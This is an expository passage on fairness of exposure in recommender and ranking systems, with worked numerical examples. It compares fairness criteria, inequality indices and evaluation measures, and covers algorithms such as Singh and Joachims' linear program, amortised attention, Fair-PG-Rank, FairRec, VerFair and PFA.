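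The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on rounding. A service that gives each of its 1,000 users ten recommendations has 10,000 places to fill. If it has 5,000 items, it must show each one twice, which uses up every place and amounts to full equality. With 5,001 items, it must show each one only once and can fill almost half of the places by relevance. With 10,001 items, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

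*Max-min fairness* ranks plans by how much the worst-off seller gets. Plan P therefore ranks above Q, because its last seller gets 2 units instead of 1. The two middle sellers get 4 fewer units in total under P than under Q, and the leading seller gets 3 more, but neither change affects the ranking. If the shop can divide exposure freely, the best plan under max-min is equal shares. Max-min and equal shares differ when equality is impossible. If one kettle suits so few shoppers that the shop can show it only twice a day, the max-min plan shows it twice and each of the others six times.

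### Lorenz efficiency

Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, object to judging fairness by inequality alone, because a platform can reduce inequality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. This is mainly a danger for users, because the total exposure of items is fixed and any exposure one item loses goes to others. A news service, however, could make its readers equally satisfied by giving them all bad recommendations.

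The alternative is to compare running totals, starting with the worst-off seller. For plan P these are 2, 5, 10 and 20, and for plan Q they are 1, 7, 13 and 20. Economists call such a series a *generalised Lorenz curve*. One plan dominates another if its running total is never lower and is higher at least once. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because the worst-off seller gets more under P, while the worst-off two and the worst-off three get more in total under Q. Both dominate a plan that gives the four sellers 11, 5, 3 and 1.

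Do and colleagues draw one curve for the exposure of items and another for the benefit to users. They call a set of rankings fair if it is *Lorenz-efficient*, meaning that no other possible set would raise either curve at some point without lowering one of them elsewhere.

This definition is very permissive. If each user's relevance scores are all different and attention falls with every position, only sorting by relevance gives users the highest total benefit. That total is the end point of the user curve, so no other ranking can match it there, and sorting by relevance is Lorenz-efficient however much exposure it gives to the top items. The criterion does rule out favouritism between exactly tied items. If two kettles are equally relevant to everybody and one always comes first, alternating them raises the item curve and leaves users no worse off. But if one kettle is more relevant by even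 0.001, always putting it first is acceptable.

Lorenz efficiency can also conflict with exposure in proportion to relevance. Do and colleagues showed that proportional exposure can both make users worse off and make exposure more unequal among items. Suppose a news page has room for one article. Reader 1 has relevance scores of 0.9 for article A and 0.1 for article B, and reader 2 has 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. If each reader sees their favourite, the articles get equal exposure and the readers' total benefit is 1.7. But A's relevance adds up to 1.5 and B's to 0.9, so proportionality requires an exposure of 1.25 for A and 0.75 for B. To meet this requirement, the service must show A to reader 2 a quarter of the time, which reduces the total benefit to 1.65.

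To choose among Lorenz-efficient rankings, a platform has to decide how much extra weight the worse-off should get. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, express this choice with *generalised Gini functions*. The platform sorts the exposures from smallest to largest, multiplies them by weights that never increase, and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with 1 = w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

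With weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, which correspond to the ordinary Gini index, plan P scores 9.25 and plan Q scores 10.25. With steeper weights of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, P scores 3.8 and Q scores 2.9. If only the first weight is above zero, the function becomes max-min fairness.

The platform applies one such function to users and one to items, and maximises

(1 − λ) × g(benefits to users) + λ × g(exposures of items)

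where λ sets the importance of items. Do and Usunier proved that if the weights fall at every step and λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the result is always Lorenz-efficient. They also proved that some choice of λ and weights leads to each Lorenz-efficient set of rankings. A platform can use the weights to protect, say, the worst-served 10% of its users. The proofs give no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, so they can't settle the choice between P and Q.

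### Three indices of inequality

Researchers usually report inequality as a single number. For exposures x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, three common indices are:

- **Gini index:** Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)
- **Jain's index:** (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)
- **Generalised entropy index:** GEI(α) = Σ [(xᵢ/x̄)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

The Gini index is half the average difference between two items, relative to the mean. Jain's index is 1 when everyone has the same exposure and 1/n when one item has it all. The parameter α in the generalised entropy index sets which part of the distribution counts most. Low values emphasise items with little exposure, and high values emphasise concentration at the top. The formula breaks down at α = 0 and α = 1, where the index takes the limiting forms

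GEI(0) = (1/n) Σ ln(x̄/xᵢ) and GEI(1) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ/x̄) ln(xᵢ/x̄)

For plan P, the differences in exposure between pairs of sellers add up to 26. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the Gini index is 52 / (2 × 16 × 5) = 0.325. Jain's index is 20² / (4 × 138) = 0.725. Dividing each exposure by the mean gives 2, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The squares of these values add up to 5.52, so GEI(2) is (5.52 − 4) / 8 = 0.190.

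| Index | Plan P (10, 5, 3, 2) | Plan Q (7, 6, 6, 1) | Fairer plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini (lower is fairer) | 0.325 | 0.225 | Q |
| Jain (higher is fairer) | 0.725 | 0.820 | Q |
| GEI(0) (lower is fairer) | 0.184 | 0.227 | P |
| GEI(1) (lower is fairer) | 0.178 | 0.147 | Q |
| GEI(2) (lower is fairer) | 0.190 | 0.110 | Q |

The indices rank the two plans differently because the plans' Lorenz curves cross. If one plan Lorenz-dominated the other, every index in the table would rank it as fairer. Jain's index equals 1 / (1 + 2 × GEI(2)), so the two measures always rank plans the same way, and reporting both adds no information about which plan is fairer.

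### Fifty near-copies against one listing

All of these criteria and indices also depend on whether the platform counts items or providers. Suppose seller A lists fifty near-identical phone cases, seller B lists one, and the shop has 102 units of exposure. Equal exposure per listing gives every case 2 units, so A gets 100 and B gets 2. Equal exposure per seller gives each seller 51 units, or 1.02 for each of A's listings.

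| Rule | Gini over listings | Gini over sellers' totals | Gini over sellers' averages per listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure per listing | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Equal exposure per seller | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

Each rule divides exposure equally when it is counted one way, by seller or by listing, and very unequally when it is counted the other way. How unequal a Gini index of 0.48 is also depends on the number of sellers or listings compared. With two sellers the index can't exceed 0.5, so 0.48 is close to the worst possible result, but with 51 listings it can reach 0.98.

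Minimum guarantees and max-min fairness have the same problem. Do and colleagues treat each item as its own producer, so A's fifty copies would count as fifty separate producers to protect. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* averages exposure over a provider's items so that catalogue size alone doesn't determine the score. By that measure, giving A 98% of the exposure is perfectly fair. A seller can also appear neglected by adding listings that nobody sees. If B had 51 units of exposure and added 49 listings that the shop never showed, B's average would fall from 51 to 1.02.

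For near-copies, counting sellers or distinct products makes more sense than counting listings, because the extra listings give shoppers no extra choice. A seller with fifty different products, however, has a better claim to more exposure than a seller with one. The platform therefore has to decide which listings are copies before it can measure fairness.

### Which measures can researchers trust?

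*Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2023) analysed eight fairness measures that are based on exposure and do not account for relevance. The paper tested the measures on six datasets with seven recommenders and found at least two flaws in each.

The most common flaw is that a measure can't reach the ends of its scale. If a service has fewer places than items, some items must go without exposure, so even the fairest possible recommendations have a Gini index above zero. A score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks bad, but it may be close to the best that any system could achieve. Other flaws affect particular measures:

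- **Coverage,** the share of the catalogue that appears at least once, ignores how often each item appears. If a service with five items shows three of them twice each, coverage is 0.6. It is still 0.6 if the service shows them three times, twice and once, although Jain's index falls from 0.6 to 0.51.
- **Shannon entropy,** in its original form, requires the logarithm of zero whenever the system leaves an item out. The researchers couldn't compute it for any of their recommenders.
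- **The share of items that reach the maximin share** is always perfect when there are fewer places than items, because the guarantee is then zero.
- **Two measures of distance from random exposure** hardly vary. When each user gets only one list, one of them is the same for every recommender.

The remaining measure, *violation of coverage disparity*, is the only one of the eight that compares the exposure of similar items. It takes pairs of recommended items with similar descriptions and averages the gaps in exposure above a tolerated level. If one kettle appears 100 times and a similar one 40 times, the gap is 0.6. The result depends on how the system represents items as numbers, since that determines which pairs count as similar. The measure also leaves out items that the system never recommends, so a shop could improve its score by never recommending the second kettle. Rampisela and colleagues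 set the similarity threshold so loosely that all recommended items counted as similar, so their experiments did not test the measure's main purpose.

The same system can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. On data from the music service Last.fm, one recommender scored 0.13 on Jain's index, 0.23 for the share of items that reached the maximin share, 0.68 on coverage and 0.76 on a corrected entropy measure. All four run from 0 to 1, and higher is fairer. Jain's index is especially strict. In an artificial test with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, each user received nine items that no one else received and one item that everyone received. Coverage was 0.9, but Jain's index was only about 0.01 because of that one shared item.

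However, most of the measures rank the recommenders similarly. Rampisela and colleagues therefore recommend the original versions only for comparing systems. To judge how fair a single system is, they recommend corrected versions of Jain's index, coverage, entropy, the Gini index and the maximin measure, which they rescaled to run from the worst achievable result to the best. They advise against the other three measures. Even the corrected maximin measure is useless when there are more items than places.

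Measures that combine fairness with relevance have more problems, and they sometimes contradict one another. Rampisela found that, of nine such measures, three mostly follow relevance scores, including versions of equal expected exposure and equity of attention, while four lean towards fairness scores that ignore relevance. The other two, which count the items that do at least 10% better or 10% worse than under a random order, follow neither consistently.

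In another artificial test, nearly all users started with the same ten irrelevant items, which Rampisela gradually replaced with relevant items that nobody had seen. Ordinary measures of relevance and fairness improved across most of their range. But five of the combined measures stayed between 0 and 0.0015, where 0 means perfectly fair, even when the recommendations were about as bad as possible. Scores on two measures got worse as the recommendations improved.

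The scores are so small partly because few items are relevant to any one user. With ten places and 10,000 items, 99.9% of user-item pairs get no exposure, and most of them should get none, so averaging over all pairs hides the errors. This is a problem with the scale of the scores and does not show that the criteria behind them are wrong. Rampisela recommends measuring fairness and relevance separately. A later paper in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* recombines the two scores by calculating how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither score can improve without the other getting worse.

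### How the index changes the order of fairness methods

*Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* tests whether the value of α changes the choice between methods for making exposure fairer. The researchers, from Hefei University of Technology, used data on Steam games (42 providers), Amazon video games (159) and beer reviews (637). They ran eight fairness methods on two base recommenders and chose settings that kept about 90% of the base recommender's NDCG.

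On Steam with one of the base recommenders, 12 of the 28 pairs of methods reversed order between α = 0 and α = 2. Seven of these reversals appeared in all five runs, four in four runs, and one in only one run. On the Amazon data with the other base recommender, the published averages imply six reversals. Despite the 12 reversals in the Steam test, PMMF, which re-ranks lists to help the worst-off providers, was best there at every value of α. On the beer data with the same base recommender, FairRec was best at α = 0 and 0.5, and another re-ranking method, ElasticRank, was best at 1 and 2.

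The choice of index matters most when the systems being compared are similar, which probably explains why these results seem to conflict with the broad agreement that Rampisela and colleagues found. They compared ordinary recommenders that spread exposure very differently, while the Hefei researchers compared methods that all aim at fairness and had similar accuracy.

GEI(0) is infinite if any provider has no exposure, so the researchers add 10⁻¹² of the mean exposure to every provider's exposure. In one run on Steam, the base recommender gave no exposure to 23 of the 42 providers and had a GEI(0) of 15.4. Each provider without exposure contributes ln(10¹²) / 42, or about 0.66, so 15.1 of the 15.4 comes from the number of these providers and the arbitrary constant. When the researchers changed the constant from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹, PMMF overtook another method, FOCF, although neither method's recommendations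 had changed. They advise also reporting the number of providers without exposure, which is much easier to interpret than GEI(0).

The generalised entropy index can also separate inequality between groups from inequality within them:

GEI(total) = GEI(between groups) + GEI(within groups)

The part between groups is the inequality that would remain if every seller in a group had the group's average exposure. In plan P, GEI(2) is 0.190. If the sellers with 10 and 5 units are large brands and the other two are small ones, the groups average 7.5 and 2.5, and the part between them is 0.125, or 66% of the total. If the large brands are instead the sellers with 10 and 2 units, the averages are 6 and 4, and the part between them is 0.020, or 11%. The total is the same in both cases, but giving small brands as a group more exposure would reduce inequality much more in the first.

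On the Amazon games data, PMMF and a method called CPFair had similar GEI(0) totals of 0.30 and 0.35. When the researchers grouped brands by catalogue size, CPFair's remaining inequality was mostly within groups, while PMMF's was split more evenly within and between groups. The results also depended on the grouping. On Steam, differences between groups usually explained much more of the inequality when the researchers grouped publishers by how often people played their games than by catalogue size.

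The researchers merged all providers with fewer than ten items into one, so none of the study's scores measure inequality among the smallest providers. On Steam, this merged provider represents 52 publishers with 27% of the games.

### What the browsing model assumes

Every index takes exposure as an input, which platforms usually estimate from logged positions and a model of how people browse. This model predicts what people look at, not what they read or buy. The table shows the Gini index for four items that always appear in the same order, under four assumptions about attention. The grid has two items in each row, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

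| Assumption | Exposure of the four items | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Every place gets the same attention | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Grid in which the second row gets half as much attention | 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.17 |
| List with DCG weights | 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 | 0.18 |
| List in which half of users go on from each position | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.38 |

In their standard form, six of the eight measures that Rampisela and colleagues analysed count how often an item appears in the list and ignore its position. A shop that always puts one kettle first and an equally good one tenth gets a perfect score for that pair, so these measures don't capture the inequality in exposure that position bias creates.

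*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke, 2022) builds on earlier evidence from Sarvi and others that an item that stands out visually gets more attention than its position predicts. Suppose a shop alternates two kettles in the top two places, and half of its users stop after the first item they look at. A model based only on position gives each kettle an average exposure of 0.75. But if one kettle has a bright discount badge and people always look at it first, it gets an exposure of 1 and the other gets 0.5, whichever is on top.

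Whether an item stands out depends on the items around it. A discount badge, for example, attracts little notice when every product has one. Heuss and colleagues knew of no model that estimates how attention is divided in lists with outliers, which are items that stand out from the rest, so they could not tell whether a system that shows these lists is fair. Their method, FELIX, changes which items appear together so that the system shows fewer lists with outliers. In their tests, it did so without reducing relevance or estimated fairness. FELIX does not measure how much attention outliers take from their neighbours, so the fairness of any remaining lists with outliers is still unknown.

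## Algorithms that share the top positions

A fairness criterion sets how much exposure each item should get, but a shop that always lists its kettles in the same order can't give two equally good ones equal exposure. One solution is *stochastic ranking*, which draws the order at random from a chosen distribution. Another is to record past exposure and rotate the items accordingly. Most of the methods below take relevance scores from an existing model and change only the order.

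### A linear program for one request

Singh and Joachims begin with a table P that has a row for each item and a column for each position. The entry P(i, j) is the probability that item i appears in position j. Every row adds up to 1 because each item must go somewhere, and every column adds up to 1 because each position holds one item. Mathematicians call such a table *doubly stochastic*. If uᵢ is the relevance of item i and vⱼ is the attention that position j gets, the problem is to find the doubly stochastic table that will

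maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ × P(i, j) × vⱼ, subject to Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ × P(i, j) × vⱼ = 0

The algorithm maximises expected DCG subject to a fairness constraint, in which the numbers fᵢ depend on the fairness criterion. For demographic parity between two sellers with three listings each, fᵢ is 1/3 for seller A's listings and −1/3 for seller B's, so the constraint makes the two sellers' average exposure equal. For disparate treatment, the platform also divides each fᵢ by that seller's average relevance.

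Both sums are linear in P, so this is a linear program. Standard software can solve it without comparing all the possible orders, which number 3.6 million for just ten items.

A shop can't display a table of probabilities, and if it filled each position by a separate draw, the same kettle might come up twice. But the Birkhoff-von Neumann theorem guarantees that every doubly stochastic table is a weighted average of complete orders. Suppose the program returns this table for three kettles:

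| Kettle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

To decompose it, the system picks any order whose entries are all above zero. The order A, B, C has entries 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7. The smallest of these, 0.2, becomes the probability of that order, and the system subtracts it from all three entries. It repeats this with what remains, which gives A, C, B a probability of 0.3 and B, A, C a probability of 0.5. For each visitor, the shop draws one of the three orders with these probabilities. With n items, (n − 1)² + 1 orders are always enough.

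### The six-item case, solved

Singh and Joachims solved the program for their six job applicants, treated here again as six kettles from two brands. They report that DCG falls from 3.8193 when sorting by relevance to 3.8031 under demographic parity. They also report that sorting by relevance gives brand A 1.7483 times as much exposure per unit of relevance as brand B.

These figures don't match the relevance scores printed with them, which run from 0.81 to 0.76 and would give 3.7716, 3.7554 and 1.7474. They match scores from 0.82 to 0.77, so the following table uses those. The position weights are 1/ln(1 + position). The natural logarithm makes every exposure and DCG 1.44 times as large as with the earlier weights, but it doesn't affect comparisons.

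| Rule | Orders shown | Average exposure, A | Average exposure, B | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 | 1.025 | 0.564 | 3.8193 |
| Demographic parity | A1 B1 A2 B2 A3 B3 (50%) or B1 A1 B2 A2 B3 A3 (50%) | 0.795 | 0.795 | 3.8031 |
| Disparate treatment | The same two orders (56.6% and 43.4%) | 0.810 | 0.780 | 3.8044 |

Parity lowers DCG by 0.42% and equal treatment lowers it by 0.39%. Other mixtures of rankings do equally well, so a solver may return a different one. For example, Singh and Joachims' solution for disparate treatment uses three rankings.

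Both constraints work like adding 0.03 to the relevance of each brand B kettle. This makes B1 level with A1, B2 with A2 and B3 with A3, and the random draw breaks the ties. Without either constraint, each brand A kettle would rank above its brand B counterpart.

If brand B's kettles had relevance scores of only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same two orders would still be the best under parity, but DCG would fall by 21%. Under disparate treatment, the program has no solution when the required ratio of exposures can't be achieved. Singh and Joachims note that adding items from neither group widens the range of possible ratios. With three other products between the two brands, A could get up to 2.24 times B's exposure, instead of 1.82 times. But if those products are poor, shoppers must scroll past them to reach B's better kettles, which helps neither the shoppers nor brand B.

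### Changing orders, small samples and computing time

When the ranking is redrawn at random for each search, a shopper who comes back for a kettle may find it in a different position. Singh and Joachims suggest basing the random draw on a hash of the user's identity, such as a fixed scrambling of the account number. Different users then get different orders, but each user gets the same order when repeating a search. The drawback is that fifty searches by one person count as only one draw, so the same items get the top positions every time.

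Random orders are also fair only in expectation. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two equally good kettles comes first. After 100 independent draws, there is about a 96% chance that each kettle has come first between 40 and 60 times. After 10,000 draws, there is about the same chance that each has come first between 49% and 51% of the time. Random ordering therefore gives much less protection to the seller of a product that few people search for.

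Computing time limits the linear program more severely. The table has 90,000 entries with 300 candidates and a million with 1,000. Yang, Xu and Ai (2023), in *Vertical Allocation-based Fair Exposure Amortizing in Ranking*, rate it as needing the most computation of the five methods they compare. They add that it assumes one set of relevance scores for everybody. On a personalised page, the platform would have to solve a new program for every user.

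Heuss and colleagues reduce the computation by ranking only the k items that the page will show, so the table has n × k entries instead of n². Their version of the decomposition also lowers the upper bound on computing time from the order of n⁴√n to k³n². With n = 1,000 candidates and k = 10 places, the bound falls by a factor of about 30,000.

A table can usually be decomposed in many ways. FELIX, the method for avoiding lists with outliers, can therefore keep the orders without outliers, add the others back together and decompose them again. On one set of academic searches, 20 rounds of this reduced the chance of showing a list with an outlier from 39% to 20%. NDCG did not change, because each item kept the same probability of appearing in each position.

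### Repaying attention debts

Biega and colleagues use no random draws. Their system records how much attention each item has received and how much it has deserved, and reorders each new list to bring the two closer. For every request, it scales the relevance scores and the position weights so that each set adds up to 1. The cost of putting item i in position j is

|Aᵢ + wⱼ − (Rᵢ + rᵢ)|

where Aᵢ and Rᵢ are the attention and relevance that the item has built up so far, wⱼ is the weight of the position and rᵢ is the item's relevance to the current request. An integer program, in which each item is either in a position or not, finds the order with the lowest total cost. The platform also sets a floor θ, and the order must reach at least that proportion of the best possible DCG.

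Suppose three kettles have relevance shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and shoppers look only at the first position. The last three columns show how much attention each kettle is still due after each request, with negative numbers for kettles that have had too much.

| Request | Shown first | Owed to A | Owed to B | Owed to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | B | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
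| 3 | C | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| 4 | A | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

After 20 requests, A has come first eight times, B seven times and C five times, and no item is owed any exposure. If every ranking had to keep at least 80% of the best DCG, C could never come first, because putting it there would give only 59%. The exposure owed to C would then grow by 0.25 with every request.

The synthetic tests show the same limits on a larger scale. Each had 100 items competing in the same ranking again and again. When all attention went to the first place, the results depended on how quickly relevance fell from one item to the next:

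| Relevance of the 100 items | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal | Unfairness returns to zero every 100 requests, whatever the floor |
| Falling in a straight line | Any floor above zero leaves more unfairness than free reordering, but floors below 0.8 still improve on plain sorting |
| Falling exponentially | With a floor of 0.5 or more, the method gives the same order as plain sorting |

When relevance fell exponentially, the method did much better if attention also fell exponentially, halving at each position. Sorting by relevance then already gave most items roughly the attention they deserved, so the system only had to reorder the list occasionally, when items below fifth place had built up a large enough shortfall in attention.

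Biega and colleagues used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944) and Hong Kong (4,529) as well as the 1,728 in Geneva. There too, unfairness could fall almost to zero once every listing had had a turn at the top, but in 20,000 requests a Hong Kong listing gets only four or five turns. The method did better when the requests alternated between seven kinds of rating, such as cleanliness and location. A listing that ranked low on one rating could rank higher on another, and these ratings had more ties at the top.

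An integer program over thousands of listings is too slow to run for each request, so the researchers considered only 100 candidates at a time. When only the first place counted, these were the most relevant listing and the 99 that had fallen furthest short of their fair share of exposure. This shortcut sometimes let unfairness build up. In Boston, at one quality floor, eventually none of the 99 was relevant enough to go first. The most relevant listing then kept taking first place, and unfairness grew steadily until around the 17,000th request, when more relevant listings had fallen far enough behind to enter the group.

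The researchers also ranked people who had answered questions on the website Stack Exchange, over about 20,000 queries. Each person appeared in only a few rankings, so it took longer to make up for exposure they had missed. On a news page, an article may lose its value before it gets a turn at the top.

Taking turns gives items their share of attention more reliably than random selection does, although the attention figures are still estimates. But the order depends on how much attention each item is owed at that moment, so a returning shopper may see a different list, and a hash of the user's identity can't prevent this.

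### Learning a random order

The methods above accept the relevance scores as they are. In *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, Singh and Joachims instead train a model that produces fair random orders directly. It gives each item a score h and draws the order with the *Plackett-Luce model*. The chance that item i comes first is

exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ)

The system removes the winner, draws second place from the remaining items in the same way, and continues to the end of the list.

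The scale of the scores determines how random the orders are. With scores of 0.80 and 0.79, the better of two kettles comes first 50.2% of the time. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises this to 73%, and multiplying them by 1,000 raises it to more than 99.99%. If the scale is too small, the best product in a long list may rarely come first. When one product has a score of 1 and 100 useless ones have a score of 0, the good product comes first only 2.6% of the time. Multiplying the scores by ten raises this to 99.5%.

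Training finds a suitable scale along with the scores themselves. The algorithm, Fair-PG-Rank, maximises

average over requests of (NDCG − λ × unfairness)

where λ sets the importance of fairness. With a fixed order, a small change in a score usually has no effect until two items suddenly change places, so the algorithm can't tell which direction improves the result. With random orders, the probabilities change smoothly. Fair-PG-Rank draws a sample of orders for each request, calculates NDCG and unfairness for each order, and adjusts the model so that better orders become more likely.

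Without the fairness term, the approach was competitive with ordinary ranking methods on a set of Yahoo searches. Its linear version scored 0.761 on NDCG, against 0.759 for an established linear method. Its neural network version scored 0.771, against 0.790 for boosted decision trees.

Singh and Joachims also built an artificial dataset in which relevance was the sum of two features, but the second was always recorded as zero for a minority of items. A shop would have a similar problem if it had no sales records for small sellers. As λ increased, Fair-PG-Rank learned to rely less on the faulty feature. The linear program, applied to relevance estimates from an ordinary regression, produced less fair rankings as the weight on fairness increased, because it divided exposure according to scores that were too low for the minority. Learning to rely less on the faulty feature is an important advantage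 of training, but it required accurate relevance labels for the minority items, which a shop may not have.

The trained model can rank new requests without solving a linear program for each one, but it is less flexible than the linear program because Plackett-Luce gives every order some chance of appearing. In the six-item case, it can't produce only the two alternating orders, and it will occasionally put the least relevant kettle first. Training also limits only the average unfairness over all requests, so rankings for a few requests can still be very unfair.

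Heuss and colleagues compared the linear program with Plackett-Luce draws based on the scores of an ordinary ranker that had no fairness training. On full-length lists from one academic search dataset, the linear program had an NDCG of 0.302 over the first ten places, against 0.269 for Plackett-Luce, and the fairness errors were almost the same. When the lists had only ten places, the two methods performed about equally well.

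### FairRec: appearances for sellers, little envy among customers

FairRec prepares the lists of all known customers together. Biswas, Patro and colleagues, in *Toward Fair Recommendation in Two-sided Platforms*, treat recommendation as a problem of dividing goods. A platform with m customers, n products and k places per customer first chooses a number α between 0 and 1, then creates

ℓ = αmk/n, rounded down

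copies of each product. With α = 1, ℓ is the maximin share. The customers take turns, and the algorithm gives each one the most relevant product that still has copies left and isn't yet on that customer's list. When this phase ends, the algorithm fills any empty places purely by relevance.

The order in which customers choose can leave some with slightly worse lists, but under this method no customer would prefer another's list once its single best item was removed. Economists call this *envy-freeness up to one item*. For products, Biswas and colleagues proved that each one appears at least once and that, with α = 1, at least n − k of them reach the full maximin share.

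A product can appear fewer times than the number of copies available. In a small example, three customers have two places each, and there are two copies each of kettles A, B and C. Customers 1 and 2 prefer A, then B, while customer 3 likes C best. In the first round, customers 1 and 2 each get A, and customer 3 gets C. In the second round, customers 1 and 2 take both copies of B. The only copy left is of C, which customer 3 already has, so the algorithm gives customer 3 a different kettle and C appears once rather than twice.

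Biswas and colleagues tested FairRec on Google Local, with 11,172 customers and 855 New York businesses, and on Last.fm, with 1,892 customers and 17,632 artists. When each customer got 20 ordinary recommendations, the less exposed half of providers received between 5% and 32% of all exposure, depending on the dataset and how the researchers estimated relevance. On Google Local, the maximin share is 261 appearances, and FairRec is proven to give at least 835 businesses that many. In the tests, almost all providers reached their minimum and customers lost little relevance. Counting only losses, providers lost on average up to 20% of the exposure they would have had under ordinary recommendations.

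FairRec's lists stay fixed until the platform recalculates them, so shoppers don't see the order change between visits, and the guarantee doesn't depend on chance. But the platform must know its customers in advance. FairRec's computing time also grows with the number of customers times products times places in each list (m × n × k). That is 191 million steps for Google Local, and ten trillion for a shop with a million customers, a million products and ten places.

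A more basic weakness is that FairRec counts all k places equally, so it does nothing about position bias.

Yang and colleagues address this with VerFair, which gives each product a minimum position-weighted exposure proportional to its relevance. Like FairRec, it fills one position for all customers before moving to the next. In their example, three customers have two positions each, and every kettle must appear twice. The numbers are relevance scores.

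| Shopper | Kettle A | Kettle B | Kettle C | List if the shop fills one shopper's list at a time | List if it fills one position at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A, B | A, B |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.90 | C, B | C, A |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 | A, C | B, C |

Filling one position at a time gives every shopper their favourite first, but the total relevance of all six places falls from 4.45 to 4.35. In the experiments, VerFair likewise did better at the top of the list. At equal fairness, it had a higher NDCG over the first three places than Biega and colleagues' method and FairCo, a controller that boosts underexposed items. Over all ten places, it did about as well as FairCo or slightly worse. VerFair therefore makes most sense where users rarely look beyond the top few items and the platform can prepare the lists in advance, as for a marketing email.

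VerFair protects the minimum exposure by filling each list from the bottom. It reserves the lower places for products that still need exposure, fills the places above them by relevance, and then sorts each list. Sorting can only move a product up from its reserved place, so the product can't lose exposure. If VerFair reserved the top places instead, sorting could move those products down and break the guarantee.

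### Running bonuses for the worst-off seller

On many platforms, users arrive one at a time and each expects a page immediately. Online max-min methods are designed for this situation and try to help the provider with the least exposure. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, P-MMF (spelled PMMF above), as treating exposure as a limited resource and updating the allocation by gradient descent. A later version, LTP-MMF, also accounts for how current recommendations affect the data used for future ones.

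This approach also uses a bonus, like the 0.03 in the six-item case, but the system finds its size by trial and error. Suppose two sellers' kettles have relevance 0.80 and 0.77 for everyone, and the shop shows one at a time. The second kettle's bonus starts at zero. After each request, the shop raises it by 0.01 if it showed the first kettle and lowers it by 0.01 if it showed the second. If ties go to the first kettle, the shop shows that kettle four times and then alternates between the two. If the gap were 0.30 instead of 0.03, the shop would show the first kettle 31 times before showing the second. A limit on the bonus can prevent a much worse product from ever coming first.

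Such a rule needs only a simple update after each request, so it is much easier to run on a large platform than an integer program. Like debt repayment, though, it can change the order of items between a shopper's visits.

### Adjusting a trained recommender

Li and colleagues propose PFA, which leaves the trained recommender unchanged and adds a small neural network, called an adapter, with about 2,100 adjustable numbers. The adapter uses the recommender's numerical descriptions of a user and an item to compute a correction, which the system adds to the item's relevance score before sorting the items as usual.

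Li and colleagues train the adapter with a smooth approximation of sorting that gives each item a probability of landing in each position. They use these probabilities to calculate each provider's expected exposure and compare it with a target. The training penalises differences between groups of providers, differences within groups, and losses in NDCG. The platform can weight these three penalties separately.

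The table shows the results on three datasets with a standard recommender and lists of 20 items. The providers are brands in the Amazon data and brewers in the beer data. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of exposure divided by its mean, and a lower value means fairer exposure.

| Dataset | Providers | NDCG | Change in NDCG | Gini index | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
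| Amazon Beauty | 196 | 0.100 → 0.094 | −5.7% | 0.73 → 0.63 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
| Amazon Movies & TV | 77 | 0.114 → 0.107 | −6.2% | 0.77 → 0.64 | 1.97 → 1.75 |
| RateBeer | 1,645 | 0.495 → 0.428 | −13.5% | 0.94 → 0.85 | 4.82 → 4.76 |

PFA had the lowest Gini index and the highest NDCG of the fairness methods tested. Li and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, but that is hard to accept for a fall of 13.5%. On the Beauty data, the adapter made exposure less fair by Jain's index, which fell from 0.19 to 0.16, and by the coefficient of variation, which always ranks results in the same way. This is probably because a few brands still received a great deal of exposure.

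Li and colleagues trained PFA to give a third of all exposure to each of three groups of providers: the top 20% by past exposure, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%. A provider in the bottom group should get three times as much exposure as one in the middle group. Even if PFA met this target exactly, the Gini index would be about 0.27. A platform can choose another target, but it would have to retrain the adapter.

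Other re-rankers can move exposure between groups without spreading it within them. CPFair, which treats re-ranking as packing the most value into a limited space, shifted the most exposure away from the top group on the Beauty data. But most of the gain went to a few providers in the middle and bottom groups, so inequality within those groups increased.

Some of the comparisons are less reliable. Li and colleagues report a Gini index of 0.88 and a coefficient of variation of 1.07 for ElasticRank, a 2025 re-ranker, on the beer data. A distribution with that coefficient of variation cannot have a Gini index above 0.62, so at least one figure is wrong or covers only some of the brewers.

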